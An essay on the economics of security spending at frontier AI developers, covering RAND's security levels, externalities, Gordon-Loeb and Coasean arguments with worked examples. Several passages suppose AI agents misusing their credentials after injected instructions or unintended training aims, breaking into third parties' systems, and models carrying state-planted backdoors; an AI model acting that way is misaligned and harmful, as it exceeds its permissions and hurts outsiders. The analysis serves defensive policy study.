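# Do frontier AI developers spend too little on security? Delayed and widely spread harm, investors, owners and competition

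## What security protects at an AI developer, and who is hurt when it fails

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train AI models that are among the most capable of their time. Security at such a company means protecting its models, code, data and computers from theft, tampering and unauthorised use. Outsiders can attack the company, and its own staff can misuse their access. So can its AI agents, which are models that use tools and passwords to carry out tasks by themselves.

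Since 2001, a small branch of economics has studied whether companies, mostly banks, software makers and the like, spend enough on security. In *Security Economics*, a guide to the field, Moore (2024) gives the usual explanation that systems often fail because the organisation best placed to protect something does not have the strongest reason to do so. Frontier AI developers differ from banks mainly in what they hold.

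### What there is to protect

Most of the attention goes to model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them has the model. RAND (2024), a US research organisation, explained the incentive to steal them by comparing costs. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while running a finished model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). A thief avoids the training cost and pays only to run the copy. Those models are now old and prices have changed, but the ratio matters more than the exact figures. At least one model that was among the most capable of its day has leaked permanently, and arguably two have.

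Training methods are also worth stealing, and they are harder to guard than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. Weights fill terabytes and can stay on a few servers, whereas a method may be a few lines of code. It also exists in documents, chat threads and the memories of the people who work with it, so an employee can reveal it in conversation without meaning to.

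Security also protects customer data, which includes the documents, code and conversations that people and companies send to the model. It protects the computing clusters too, where an intruder could spoil a training run as well as steal from it. By August 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released a draft analysis of threats to data centres built for AI, which *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) summarises.

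The permissions of AI agents are the newest thing that security protects. An agent that writes code or runs experiments needs logins, network access and the right to execute programs. It can misuse all of these if an attacker slips it instructions or if training left it with aims that nobody intended. Thiergart (2025) argued in *Security*, a talk on data centres and weights, that developers should treat such systems as a new type of insider threat. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) take the same view in the draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, but its first version contains no measures aimed specifically at models with aims of their own.

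### The five security levels

The usual measure of a developer's security is RAND's scale from SL1 to SL5, built from interviews with about thirty experts and a list of 38 ways to steal model weights. Each level corresponds to a class of attacker that the defences would probably stop, and its benchmark lists the measures the experts thought this would take.

SL1 is meant to stop amateur attackers, meaning hobbyists and more practised hackers who attack indiscriminately. A developer at this level may have only one person working on security. It takes the same precautions as any careful office, such as requiring a second factor at login and installing software updates within two weeks.

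SL2 is meant to stop professional attackers looking for an easy victim. At this level, a developer keeps its model weights on servers and off laptops, has an outside firm test its defences, and has someone qualified on call day and night. SL2 is not designed to stop insiders, even though RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a company that has reached only this level.

SL3 adds insiders, crime syndicates and industrial spies to the attackers a developer must defend against, and it is the first level that noticeably affects researchers' work. The benchmark requires a security team of two dozen people or 5 per cent of headcount, whichever is larger. No employee may read the weights directly in ordinary work. Up to 100 people may run their own code on the weights through a channel too narrow to carry them out, up to 50 may work with them freely on an isolated network, and up to 20 may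 make copies. Much of the popular software for debugging models and studying their internals breaks these rules, so a developer that adopted the rules would have to rebuild its tools or do without them.

SL4 is meant to protect against the ordinary operations of leading state hacking groups, the kind that the top countries can mount more than a hundred times a year. It requires a security team of about 100 people, at least ten of them with first-hand experience of such groups. A company of more than 2,000 people already needs a team that size under SL3's 5 per cent rule, so payroll is not really the difference between the levels. Hardware limits the data that can leave the machines holding the weights to perhaps 5 per cent of the weights' size in a year. Changes to the code that handles the weights wait at least 24 hours for review. The security team can veto product decisions, even commercially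 important ones.

SL5 is meant to withstand the handful of operations to which the most capable states give top priority. Thiergart and colleagues describe such an attack as the equivalent of 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Their draft would cut the developer's research network off from the outside world, keep each store of weights inside one building, and move large transfers on encrypted physical media. They concede that training one model across several sites might become infeasible. Nevo, who led the work on the original scale, estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale SL5 facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars.

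Nobody could buy SL5 in 2024. RAND thought the missing pieces might take about five years to develop and deploy, and doubted that anyone would start without a push from outside. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to have the option by 2028 or 2029, which means planning buildings and chips years ahead. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* predicts that, on the default path, AI systems will probably automate AI research before anyone reaches SL5. The scale is still in use. A workshop that NIST (2026) scheduled for July had sessions on an SL3 standard and on an SL5 overlay (a set of additions to an existing government standard).

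The scale covers only the theft of weights, which matters for any argument about money. A developer could reach SL3 and still be careless with customer data or with what its agents may do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues drew up a parallel set of five levels for training methods. They expect the upper two to reduce productivity more than the same levels do for weights, because restrictions have to cover conversations, travel and documents.

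The other caution is that the experts agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system would seriously hinder a top state operation. They disagreed most about measures that slow research, especially whether the number of people with access to the weights must be cut to the low tens. Thiergart, who favours SL5, also says that the compartmentalisation typical of US government programmes would reduce developers' productivity by a prohibitive amount. (In May 2025 she guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3.) If the pessimists are right, much of the money spent on the highest level would buy little protection, and a developer that declined to spend it would not be negligent.

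### Three failures and their victims

If a state steals the weights of a frontier model, the developer immediately loses part of its lead, possibly without knowing. Several national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the attacks they knew about by the best-resourced states never became public. The thief can then strip out the safety training and run the model with nobody watching. If the copy later helps someone attack a hospital's computers, the hospital is harmed months or years after the theft. To blame the developer, the hospital would have to show that this model made the difference, when the attacker might have used a rival's model or a free one. Tampering can take even longer to cause harm. Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a hidden backdoor for use in wartime, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime.

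Leaks of customer data have a longer history. In 2017 the US credit bureau Equifax exposed the credit reports of 143 million people. According to Moore, the breach could hurt not only Equifax but also the individuals, the banks and healthcare organisations that faced more fraud, and the US government, since the files covered employees with security clearances. Notification laws often force a company to announce such a leak, so people know who leaked the data. But a single fraud two years later usually can't be traced to one company, because the victim's details may have escaped from several by then. An AI developer's business customers are in a somewhat better position than the strangers whose data Equifax held, because they have a contract with the developer, though it may cap what they can recover.

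An AI agent that breaks into a third party's systems does its damage quickly. Within days or weeks, the owner has to shut systems down, replace passwords and pay investigators. Tracing the break-in to the developer also takes few steps, because the agent ran on machines and accounts the developer controlled, and both sides should have logs. But the victim had no prior dealings with the developer, such as a purchase or an agreement.

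| Failure | Who loses | How soon | Can the loss be traced to the developer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stolen weights | The developer; later, the victims of whoever uses the copy | The developer at once, perhaps unknowingly; others after months or years | The theft, sometimes; a particular later harm, hardly ever |
| Leaked customer data | Customers, people named in the data, banks and others who face fraud; the developer, through lost business | Days to years | The leak, usually; a particular fraud, seldom |
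| Agent enters a third party's systems | The owner of the systems, perhaps its users; the developer, through inquiries and lost trust | Hours to weeks | Usually, if someone notices the intrusion |

The timings are rough judgements, since nobody seems to have measured them for AI developers.

### What "too little" means

The private loss from a security failure is the part the developer bears, and the external loss is the part that falls on everyone else. Economists call a loss or benefit an externality when it falls on people who are not party to the decision that caused it. Harm is diffuse when it is spread over so many people, or is so hard to trace, that few victims have reason or means to claim for it. External losses are not always diffuse. When an agent breaks into one company, nearly all the loss may be external and hardly any of it diffuse, because a single victim with lawyers knows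 whom to claim against. Harm from the misuse of stolen weights is likely to be both external and diffuse.

Underinvestment means spending less than the amount at which one more dollar would cut society's expected loss by exactly one dollar. In the equations below, z is spending, p(z) is the chance of a failure, P is the private loss and E is the external loss. A developer that counts only its own losses spends until the last dollar cuts its expected loss by one dollar, which happens when −p′(z) × P = 1. The best level of spending for society satisfies −p′(z) × (P + E) = 1. Moore notes that such models normally assume each additional dollar reduces expected loss by less than the one before. The best z for society is therefore larger than the developer's whenever E is above zero.

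Suppose a theft would cost the developer $100 million and everyone else $900 million, and a new measure would lower the chance of theft by two percentage points. The measure is then worth $2 million to the developer and $20 million to society as a whole. If it costs $5 million, the developer rationally declines it, which is underinvestment because the measure is worth more to society than it costs. If it costs $30 million, the developer should decline it, because it costs more than it is worth even to society. The cost has to include slower research as well as wages and hardware, and the experts could not agree on the cost of slower research. A court award or a contract can also change the developer's incentive by turning external loss (E) into private loss (P).

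### Three claims that tend to travel together

Critics of AI developers' security tend to say that the developers spend too little, that markets are the reason, and that a different owner would spend more. But developers might spend too little for some other reason, and even if markets are the reason, a different owner might not spend more.

The security levels alone cannot show that developers spend too little, because they match measures to attackers without specifying which attackers a given model needs to withstand. Judging the amount spent also requires an estimate of the expected loss, which is mostly guesswork for frontier models.

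Weak security at AI developers may have causes other than the market. Managers may misjudge the danger, the technology may not exist, as with SL5 in 2024, and vetting staff against foreign intelligence services may take powers that only a government has. Nevo does blame the market, arguing that companies feel only a fraction of the harm and that a company that invests heavily in security on its own falls behind its rivals. These two explanations need separate tests, because a developer with no competitors would still have little reason to count other people's losses, even though it would have no rivals to fall behind.

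Any comparison with a different owner has to be with an actual alternative, such as a foundation, a founder with voting control or a state. Removing shareholders does not guarantee good security. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that have suffered severe breaches despite heavy investment. These agencies also attract the most capable attackers, which weakens the example, but their breaches are still a reason not to assume that the claim about ownership follows from the claim about markets.

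That leaves four positions to test. They overlap, and more than one may turn out to be partly right.

1. The market underprices security. Developers then guard what they themselves would lose and neglect what would fall on others, most of all where the harm is late and diffuse.
2. The market prices it tolerably. Fear of losing the model, the customers or the right to operate is strong enough to protect most outsiders too, and spending rises with the stakes without anyone forcing it.
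3. The owners' horizon and control decide. Developers in similar markets then spend differently according to how long their owners expect to stay and who can overrule the managers.
4. Competition decides. Even a patient and well-meaning owner then holds back while rivals do, and spends more once they all face the same rule.

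## The case that markets pay for too little security

The view that markets pay for too little security grew out of a comparison of cash-machine fraud. In the United States, a bank that rejected a customer's complaint about a withdrawal had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks in those countries became careless until epidemics of fraud made them more careful, while US banks suffered much less fraud. In *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001), the Cambridge computer scientist Ross Anderson drew from this what is now the usual explanation of security failures, that the people who can protect a system are not the ones who suffer when it fails.

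Anderson also reported that the US banks spent less on security than the European ones, but spent it more effectively. His opening example therefore shows bad incentives leading to bad spending rather than too little spending. Moore retells the story in his 2024 guide, but he stresses the British banks' weaker incentive to invest and leaves out the comparison of budgets. An AI developer could also spend badly, by having a large security budget and using most of it to prevent harm to itself.

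The economist Hal Varian, whom Anderson cites, described a clearer case of underspending. In early 2000 attackers took over large numbers of computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. Varian argued that people might happily pay $100 for software to protect their own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop strangers from using that machine to attack Amazon or Microsoft. *Economics of Information Security* (2005), a short introduction to the field, says the Internet is insecure partly because liability for attacks is so diffuse.

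*The Economics of Cybersecurity* (Moore, 2010) extended the argument to electricity companies, which had connected their control systems to the Internet because it made remote administration easier and let them hire ordinary network engineers. The companies kept the savings, but a long blackout would cost the public far more than it cost the utility in lost sales, so Moore expected them to underinvest in preventing one. He found a similar pattern in Internet protocols. Few organisations adopted the secure versions of the Internet's naming and routing systems, which bring little benefit until many others have upgraded. SSH, which protects remote logins, immediately helps whoever installs it, and it spread widely.

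Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) apply this reasoning to AI in the *International AI Safety Report*, which was written with advice from more than 100 experts. In a passage on market failures, they argue that companies have less incentive to invest in safety measures when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. They add that much of the potential harm from AI falls on third parties, such as a person depicted without consent in sexual images that someone else made with an AI system. That harm does not appear in the developer's accounts. The passage is about safety measures in general rather than security spending, and it cites other work for the claim instead of presenting its own measurements. The argument extends easily to security, though, because the harm from stolen model weights can also be diffuse, delayed and nearly impossible to trace.

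### How much a company should spend

None of this gives an amount. The standard model for that comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A company has something to protect and chooses how much to spend on it, so as to make this sum as small as possible:

z + L × S(z, v)

Here z is spending on security, L is the loss from a breach, v is the chance of a breach if the company spends nothing, and S(z, v) is the chance of a breach after it spends z. Gordon and Loeb include the chance of an attack in L, so a loss of 2,000 with a 50% chance of an attack counts as 1,000. They make the usual assumption of diminishing returns and also assume that no finite amount of spending reduces the chance of a breach to zero. The best amount to spend is again the one at which the last dollar reduces the expected loss by one dollar.

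In the model's best-known result, Gordon and Loeb proved that for two broad families of S, the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e, or about 37 per cent, of the expected loss vL. In one family, each dollar removes a fixed proportion k of the remaining chance of a breach. The best spending, as a share of vL, is then ln(x)/x, where x = k × v × L. At x = 1 the share is zero, because security does too little to be worth buying. The share peaks at 1/e when x = e (about 2.7) and then declines, because a small budget now removes most of the expected loss. In the simplest version of the other family, the peak is only 25 per cent.

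The 37 per cent is a ceiling, though people sometimes treat it as a budget, and the best amount is often well below it. It also assumes that a company can buy security in small increments. If a single indivisible measure costs 90 and removes an expected loss of 100, a company should buy it, even at 90 per cent of the expected loss. Gordon and Loeb acknowledge that fixed costs raise the share, and they assume a company that already has basic security in place. Some of what a frontier developer would need for the highest security levels is indivisible in this way. An isolated data centre, for example, offers little protection until it is complete.

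A less famous result may matter more here. In one of the two families, the best level of spending rises with vulnerability at first and then falls back to zero, because some information can leak from so many places that protecting it costs more than it saves. With one set of numbers, Gordon and Loeb found that spending was worthwhile only if the initial chance of a breach was between about 10 and 70 per cent. Their example of information this hard to protect is the news that a company is trying to sell one of its divisions, because any employee or business contact could leak it. An AI developer's training methods are arguably closer to this example than its model weights are.

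Gordon and Loeb's model holds the threat fixed, so attackers never respond to the defences. They exclude catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, reasoning that a company facing ruin would no longer weigh risks by their average cost. Moore cautions that they chose the breach curves for mathematical convenience and that devising an empirically validated model is still an open problem. The model can still show how much each part of the argument contributes.

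### Adding other people's losses

The 2002 Gordon-Loeb model included only the company's own losses. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015), in *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, added losses to others. They concluded that the best level of security spending for society exceeds the best level for the company by at most 37 per cent of the expected losses to others.

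In an invented example, a developer that adds nothing to its security faces a 10 per cent chance of a serious theft, which would cost it $1,000 million. If it spends z million dollars on extra security, the chance falls to S = v/(0.1z + 1), where v is the original 10 per cent. The first $10 million halves the chance to 5 per cent, but halving it again takes another $20 million, and halving it a third time takes another $40 million.

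Without any spending on security, the developer's expected loss is 100. The developer does best for itself by spending 21.6, which leaves a 3.2 per cent chance of theft. Now suppose that a theft would also cost other people 9,000. The best amount for society is then 90, which leaves a 1 per cent chance. If the developer spends 21.6 instead of 90, it is about 47 better off and everyone else is about 195 worse off, a net loss of about 148. The total loss from a theft is ten times the developer's own loss, but the best spending is only about four times as high, because each further dollar of security reduces the risk by less.

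The increase from 21.6 to 90 is under 8 per cent of the expected external loss, so the 37 per cent limit is a poor guide to the likely size of the gap. The limit is also best read as applying to the ceiling on spending, not to every increase. On this same curve, the best amount is zero for a developer with a private loss of 100, though any larger loss would justify some spending. Adding an external loss of 10 raises the best amount to about 0.49, which is tiny but nearly half of the extra expected loss of 1.

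There is a little evidence that companies leave out other people's losses when they decide how much to spend on security. *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (Gordon, Loeb and colleagues, 2015), written for a project funded by the US Department of Homeland Security, reports interviews with senior executives who helped to make these decisions. The executives gave externalities "little, if any, consideration". Their companies spent between 3 and 12 per cent of their IT budgets on security. In a larger survey for the same project, companies of every kind had trouble estimating even their own future losses. The interviews are evidence of how companies normally behave, but they took place before OpenAI and Anthropic existed. Both profess public aims that an ordinary retailer does not, so a developer might behave differently.

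Responsibility is also harder to trace for some external losses than for others. *Understanding Cyber Market Failures* (Healey, Kaplan and McNeill, 2025) contrasts two cases. In 2021 criminals disrupted Colonial Pipeline, and one company's weak security affected millions of US energy customers. In 2016 teenagers used hundreds of thousands of hijacked webcams and similar devices to disrupt much of the Internet in North America, and many owners and manufacturers were to blame. A theft of model weights may start with one company at fault, as with Colonial, but responsibility for the eventual harm may be spread more widely, as with the webcams.

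Some of the external loss can fall on paying customers. Garcia and Horowitz (2006), in *The Potential for Underinvestment in Internet Security*, modelled the incentives to guard against a long, large-scale Internet outage, and based their case for underinvestment on the social value of what people consume. During an outage, a provider loses its fees, while its users lose whatever the connection was worth to them beyond the fee. A hospital or bank that has built its work around one AI model is in the same position as those users if an attacker disables or tampers with the model.

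### Losses that come late

Gordon and Loeb's model covers a single moment and has no interest rate, though they suggest that a company could count future losses at their present value (what they are worth today). Suppose that all the losses in the example arrive ten years after the spending. A developer that discounts at 15 per cent a year, roughly what investors might demand from a risky company, values its future loss of 1,000 at 247 and spends only 5.7. If society discounts at 3 per cent, a rate more typical of public projects, the total loss of 10,000 is worth about 7,440 today, and the best amount to spend is 76.

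The delay also lowers the best amount for society, from 90 to 76. That drop is not a market failure, because people reasonably care less about a loss in ten years than about the same loss tomorrow. The failure lies in the gap between the developer's discount rate and society's. A developer that ignored other people's losses but discounted at 3 per cent would spend about 17, so the high discount rate accounts for about 12 of the shortfall of 71, and the external loss for the other 59. (The split depends on the order of the calculation. If the developer first counts everybody's losses and then changes its discount rate, the rate accounts for about 37.) At 15 per cent, a private loss of this size has no effect on the developer's decision if it is more than about sixteen and a half years away. An owner who expects to sell within a year or two may give delayed losses even less weight.

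Late harm is also harder to trace, which would reduce the developer's incentive even if it did not discount future losses. Suppose the law made the developer pay for every loss that victims could trace to it, and they could trace one dollar in twenty. The developer would then count 450 of the 9,000 as its own and, with no discounting, spend about 28 instead of 90.

All this bears on stolen weights and wartime backdoors. It has little to do with break-ins by AI agents, where the damage comes quickly.

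### Buyers who cannot judge security

The usual argument that customers may not reward the developer that protects them best comes from George Akerlof's account of the used-car market. Moore illustrates it with 50 good cars worth $2,000 each and 50 bad ones ("lemons") worth $1,000 each, where only the sellers know which is which. A buyer who expects an even chance of either would offer $1,500, but nobody with a good car will sell at that price. Once buyers notice this, the price falls to about $1,000 and only lemons sell.

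Anderson used the same reasoning in 2001 to explain why bad security products drive out good ones. A buyer can see the price and the features but not the security, so a seller who pays for better security earns nothing extra for it. Healey and colleagues point out that even a company's chief information security officer has no easy way to tell whether a product is secure. A business choosing between two AI models can compare their answers, speed and price in an afternoon, but it can't see how many of the developer's staff are able to copy the business's documents or the model's weights.

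Anderson was sceptical of the obvious remedy, independent certification. Under an older American scheme, the government evaluated products it would itself rely on. Under the later Common Criteria, the vendor pays the evaluator and so has a reason to look for the one who asks the fewest questions. Anderson had taken part in about half a dozen disputed evaluations under those rules and thought none had gone satisfactorily. An AI developer that hires its own auditor would have the same reason to look for a lenient one.

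The lemons argument supports a narrower conclusion than people often draw from it. Moore says that ignorance about security probably means money goes to the wrong defences, and that it does not show whether society spends too little or too much. Buyers also learn something whenever a breach becomes public.

Even a perfectly informed customer would pay mostly for its own protection. A law firm that uses a model to draft contracts cares a great deal about its own files and much less about whether a foreign intelligence service has a copy of the weights. The lemons argument can therefore explain why a developer protects its customers badly, but it explains almost nothing about why a developer would fail to protect people who aren't its customers.

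### Security that depends on the weakest company

A developer's security also depends on other companies. It may rent computers from a cloud provider, give contractors access to its systems, or let a partner host its model, and a thief needs only one copy of the model. Moore cites Howard Kunreuther and Geoffrey Heal's point that one company's precautions also protect others, who may then take fewer of their own. He also cites Varian's case in which everyone is only as safe as the least careful company. In that case no company invests in security, because each expects the others to leave it exposed anyway.

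The strength of this effect depends on how poor the weakest company's security is. Suppose a developer could remove its own 10 per cent chance of losing weights worth 1,000 to it. If it held the only copy, this would be worth 100. If a partner holds another copy with a separate 10 per cent chance of theft, the overall chance falls from 19 to 10 per cent, and the measure is still worth 90. The incentive becomes small only when the partner's security is very poor. If the partner's chance of theft is 80 per cent, the overall chance falls from 82 to 80 per cent, and the measure is worth 20. A frontier developer can also write security requirements into its partners' contracts, which the owners of the hijacked webcams could not do with one another.

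Interdependence can even lead developers to spend too much on security. If a thief would be content with any of several similar models, each developer gains by being harder to steal from than its competitors, and part of its spending just diverts the thief to one of them. The developer gets the full benefit of that spending, but the public gets very little. Which effect is stronger depends on whether attackers want a particular company's model or any good one, and that can't be determined from a general economic model.

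### Losses larger than the company

A company is judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it might owe, and so has no financial reason to prevent harm beyond what it could pay for. Moore, summarising work by legal scholars including Steven Shavell, lists this among the conditions in which liability works badly. Suppose the developer in the example were liable for the full 10,000 but owned only 2,000 in assets. It could lose no more than 2,000, so it would spend about 35 instead of 90, even if the damages were raised to a million.

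The effect is greatest for the catastrophic losses that Gordon and Loeb left out of their model, so the standard result is least reliable for those losses. The effect matters only if the law would otherwise make the developer pay. Whether frontier developers are too poor to pay is an empirical question about their finances. Rules set in advance would avoid the problem, since a company can follow a rule even if it could pay little in damages. But Moore notes that such rules work poorly when the regulator does not know how large the harm could be or what the minimum standard should be, and he thought regulators knew neither about computer security in 2010.

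### What carries the argument for an AI developer

Some of the loss would almost certainly fall on others, but the rest of the argument is less certain. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that an external loss is not automatically a market failure, because the people affected may be able to bargain over it. The claim that developers disregard such losses is based on what other companies do.

The argument also assumes that spending on security is effective. In the example, the first 10 million halves the chance of theft. If halving it took 1,000 million, the best amount to spend would be zero for both the developer and society, even with an external loss of 9,000 million. Basic precautions are probably well worth their cost, but RAND's experts could not agree about the higher security levels.

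Above all, nobody has measured the external loss. Harry Coker, then the US national cyber director, complained that the gap between the cyber risk worth reducing for a business and the risk worth reducing for society was poorly understood. Healey and colleagues, who report his remark, describe the literature on such market failures as mostly anecdotes and examples. Moore reports that researchers lack the data to estimate the harm at all for espionage and intellectual property theft, the categories closest to the theft of model weights.

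This gap in knowledge is serious because the result depends heavily on the size of the external loss. The table varies only that loss in the example, assuming no delay.

| External loss | Developer spends | Best for society | Waste if the developer stops at 21.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 21.6 | 23.2 | 0.1 |
| 1,000 | 21.6 | 34.7 | 5.4 |
| 9,000 | 21.6 | 90 | 148 |
| 99,000 | 21.6 | 306 | about 2,560 |

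All four rows show underinvestment, but the amount ranges from too small to justify the cost of a regulator in the top row to enormous in the bottom row. Showing only that others would lose something is not enough to tell which row a frontier developer is in.

The external loss from a theft also depends on what other models the thief could get. If a criminal group could do nearly as much harm with a rival's model or a free one, a developer that guards its own weights prevents only the difference in harm, which may be small. Its security matters more when the stolen model can do something that no other available model can, because that security may then be the only barrier to the harm. A new model could lose that unique ability within a year as other developers catch up.

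When a number is unknown, Moore suggests working out how large it would have to be to change the decision. Suppose that facilities at RAND's highest security level cost $20 billion, near the low end of Nevo's "tens of billions", and reduce the chance of theft over their lifetime by 20 percentage points. They are worth building if a theft would cost society more than $100 billion. Someone who thinks a stolen model could help to cause a pandemic will readily believe that a theft could do that much harm, but someone who expects the thief to gain a few months' use of a model that will soon be obsolete will not.

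## The case that markets price security well enough

Defenders of the market accept that security failures hurt outsiders but deny that this shows a market failure. In *Is There a Cybersecurity Market Failure?*, a working paper for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, Dourado (2012) calls it "a colossal error" to infer market failure from an externality alone. By his definition, a market fails when people miss a trade that would make at least one of them better off without making anyone, including bystanders, worse off.

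Dourado gives the example of baseball fans who stand up to see a long hit. Each one blocks the person behind, until everybody is standing and nobody sees any better. If they would all rather sit, they have missed a bargain to stay seated. Economists cannot observe a bargain that did not happen, so they have to infer it, and Dourado thinks that advocates of security regulation mostly skip this step. He claims that the evidence of failure in security markets is weak and that any failure is smaller than it looks, not that these markets never fail.

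### Bargaining over the damage

*The Problem of Social Cost* (Coase, 1960) gives the classic reason to doubt that externalities prove market failure. In its example, a cattle-raiser lives next to a farmer. Three steers trample $6 worth of crops a year, four trample $10 worth, and a fence costs $9 a year. If the cattle-raiser has to pay for the damage, he will put up a fence once he wants a fourth steer. If he owes nothing, the farmer will pay up to $9 to have the fence built. The fence gets built under either rule, though the rule determines who pays for it.

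Medema (2020) states the general result that if people are rational and transactions cost nothing, resources will go to their efficient use however the law first distributes the rights. In practice, people need to know who holds which right, and transaction costs have to be low. IMF's *Externalities* adds that neither side must know much more than the other. Such bargaining can work in real markets. Steven Cheung talked to beekeepers and apple growers and found that growers routinely pay for pollination, which economists had cited for twenty years as a market failure because the bees supposedly pollinated the trees for nothing.

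Business customers of an AI developer come closest to meeting these conditions. A bank knows which developer holds its documents and already has a contract with it, so it can pay extra for separate storage or earlier deletion. Dourado makes a similar argument about consumers, who can choose a company that promises in its terms to tell them about any breach. The weak point is that customers can't easily check how well a developer protects their data, and a promise to report breaches is worth little if the developer doesn't notice them.

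Stolen weights are much harder to bargain over. A hospital that criminals will attack with a stolen model in two years does not know it yet, and neither do the thousands of other possible victims. Coase writes that a bargain involves finding the other party, negotiating, drawing up a contract and checking that both sides keep to it. When bargains cost too much, a single firm can sometimes take over the activities on both sides and decide the matter internally. Coase conceded that the cost of administering such a firm could be prohibitive for smoke that affects "a vast number of people", and he named direct government regulation as an alternative. A government could also bargain on the public's behalf by paying a developer for more protection than the developer needs for itself.

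An AI agent that breaks into someone's systems resembles the straying steer in Coase's example, except that the victim could be anyone with a computer on the Internet. The developer and the victim don't know beforehand that they have anything to negotiate. The argument that markets price security well enough then has to rely on Coase's other case, in which the cattle owner pays for all the damage and therefore counts it among his costs. No bargain is needed in that case, but the developer must actually pay for the damage its agent does.

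Coase also pointed out that preventing harm to one side imposes a cost on the other, so it makes sense for whoever can avoid the harm most cheaply to do so, and that may be the victim. During the 2008 war between Russia and Georgia, a Georgian newspaper under a flood of hostile traffic moved its site to Blogger, which runs on Google's much larger network. Dourado thinks shared hosting like this protects websites far more cheaply than teaching millions of people to keep their computers free of infection.

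The same reasoning might apply to hospitals. A hospital that cheaply fixes the known flaws in its software is safer against attackers using any model, whereas guarding one developer's weights protects it only against attackers using that model. This is a good argument against very expensive protection of weights as long as victims can take cheap precautions. It is weak if the fear is that a stolen model will help someone make a new pathogen.

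Where individual bargains are impractical, Dourado expects other arrangements to develop. A bar owner chooses a smoking rule with all the customers in mind, because the bar's value depends on their custom. Internet providers rely on informal contacts between their security staff, who help one another stop attacks and expect the same help in return. Frontier developers are also few and deal with one another repeatedly, so they could probably develop similar habits. But Internet providers can retaliate against a careless provider by blocking its traffic, while a stranger whose systems an AI agent has entered has no comparable way to retaliate against the developer.

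### When a developer's own interest is enough

Even without bargaining, a company acting only in its own interest may protect outsiders fully. This argument goes back to a 1962 article by James Buchanan and William Craig Stubblebine. Knowledge Problem, an economics blog, explains it with a keen gardener whose flowers delight the neighbours. If a neighbour offers $20 in thanks and the gardener would plant no more flowers as a result, the payment only moves money from one person to another. The neighbours' pleasure is an externality that needs no correction.

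Economists call such an externality inframarginal, because it comes from spending the company would make anyway rather than from an additional dollar. Suppose a theft of weights would cost a developer $1 billion, because rivals would copy the model and take its customers, and would cost everyone else $500 million. Strict access rules cost $5 million and lower the chance of theft by six percentage points, which is worth $60 million to the developer. A hardware limit on outgoing data costs $10 million and lowers it by another three points, which is worth $30 million. The developer therefore buys both, and outsiders get protection worth $45 million for free. If no other measure would reduce the risk, outsiders would gain nothing by paying for more security.

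An isolated building that costs $100 million could cut the chance of theft by another half a percentage point. It is worth $5 million to the developer and $7.5 million to society, so the developer is right to refuse it unless the loss to others exceeds $19 billion. But in the previous section's example, which used a smooth curve, every extra dollar bought a little more safety, so any loss to others meant that the developer spent at least slightly too little. The disagreement is therefore largely about which useful measures remain once a developer has finished protecting itself.

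Dourado thought that companies running critical infrastructure, such as the financial system, had little reason to underspend on security as long as the government does not regulate their returns. They would lose enormous sums in a serious disruption, and their critics had named few worthwhile precautions that they neglected. If these companies did spend too little, he suspected that not knowing what else would work was a bigger obstacle than lacking an incentive. He accepted that regulated public utilities might underinvest, but he would call that a government failure rather than a market failure. He also cited a 2000 estimate by Kevin Soo Hoo that the last dollar companies spent on security earned less than the last dollar they spent on other technology, which suggests overinvestment. But a company's return normally leaves out what its security spending saves other people, so a company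 can spend more than is in its own interest while still spending less than would be best for others.

His complaint about missing examples is less persuasive for frontier AI. RAND's security levels include dozens of specific measures, and Thiergart guessed in May 2025 that most frontier laboratories were only beginning on SL3. Part of the complaint is still valid, because the experts disagreed about whether the measures at the higher levels would work. It applies most directly to SL5, where some of the technology is missing, but a developer could have paid for research into it.

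How strongly self-interest motivates a developer to protect its weights also depends on who might steal them. A developer has strong reasons to keep them from a rival, since the rival's gain would largely be the developer's loss. Customers might benefit from a cheaper copy, in which case the developer would guard the weights more closely than the public would want.

Theft by a state fits the argument less well. If the state hands the model to its own companies, the developer faces a new competitor, just as it would after theft by a rival. If an intelligence service keeps the copy for hacking, the developer may lose no customers and never find out. Some defences, such as access rules, hinder both a competitor's spies and foreign agents. A developer that wants to protect its trade secrets could plausibly have reason to reach SL3 on RAND's scale, which covers insiders and industrial spies. It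 has much less reason to pay for SL4, which requires defences that hold against leading state hacking groups.

Secrecy also loses commercial value as rivals catch up, and a developer that publishes its weights has no such secret to protect. But a model that rivals can match is usually less dangerous to lose. A harder case for this argument is a model that its developer has decided is too dangerous to sell, because it brings in no revenue, although the developer may still value it for research.

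The motive hardly applies to break-ins by agents. An agent can enter a stranger's systems while the weights stay in place, so the developer loses no secret. A limit on outgoing data tight enough to keep terabytes of weights inside may still let through the few commands an intrusion needs. The developer has other reasons to prevent such a break-in, such as avoiding inquiries and lost trust, but these don't depend on how valuable its model is to a thief.

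### Companies that sell the remedy

A different defence of markets rests on how quickly they correct their mistakes. Economists of the Austrian school, such as Friedrich Hayek and Israel Kirzner, treat competition as a process of discovery, in which an inefficiency gives someone a chance to make money by correcting it. On this view, a list of breaches proves little without evidence of whether anyone fixed the causes, and how fast.

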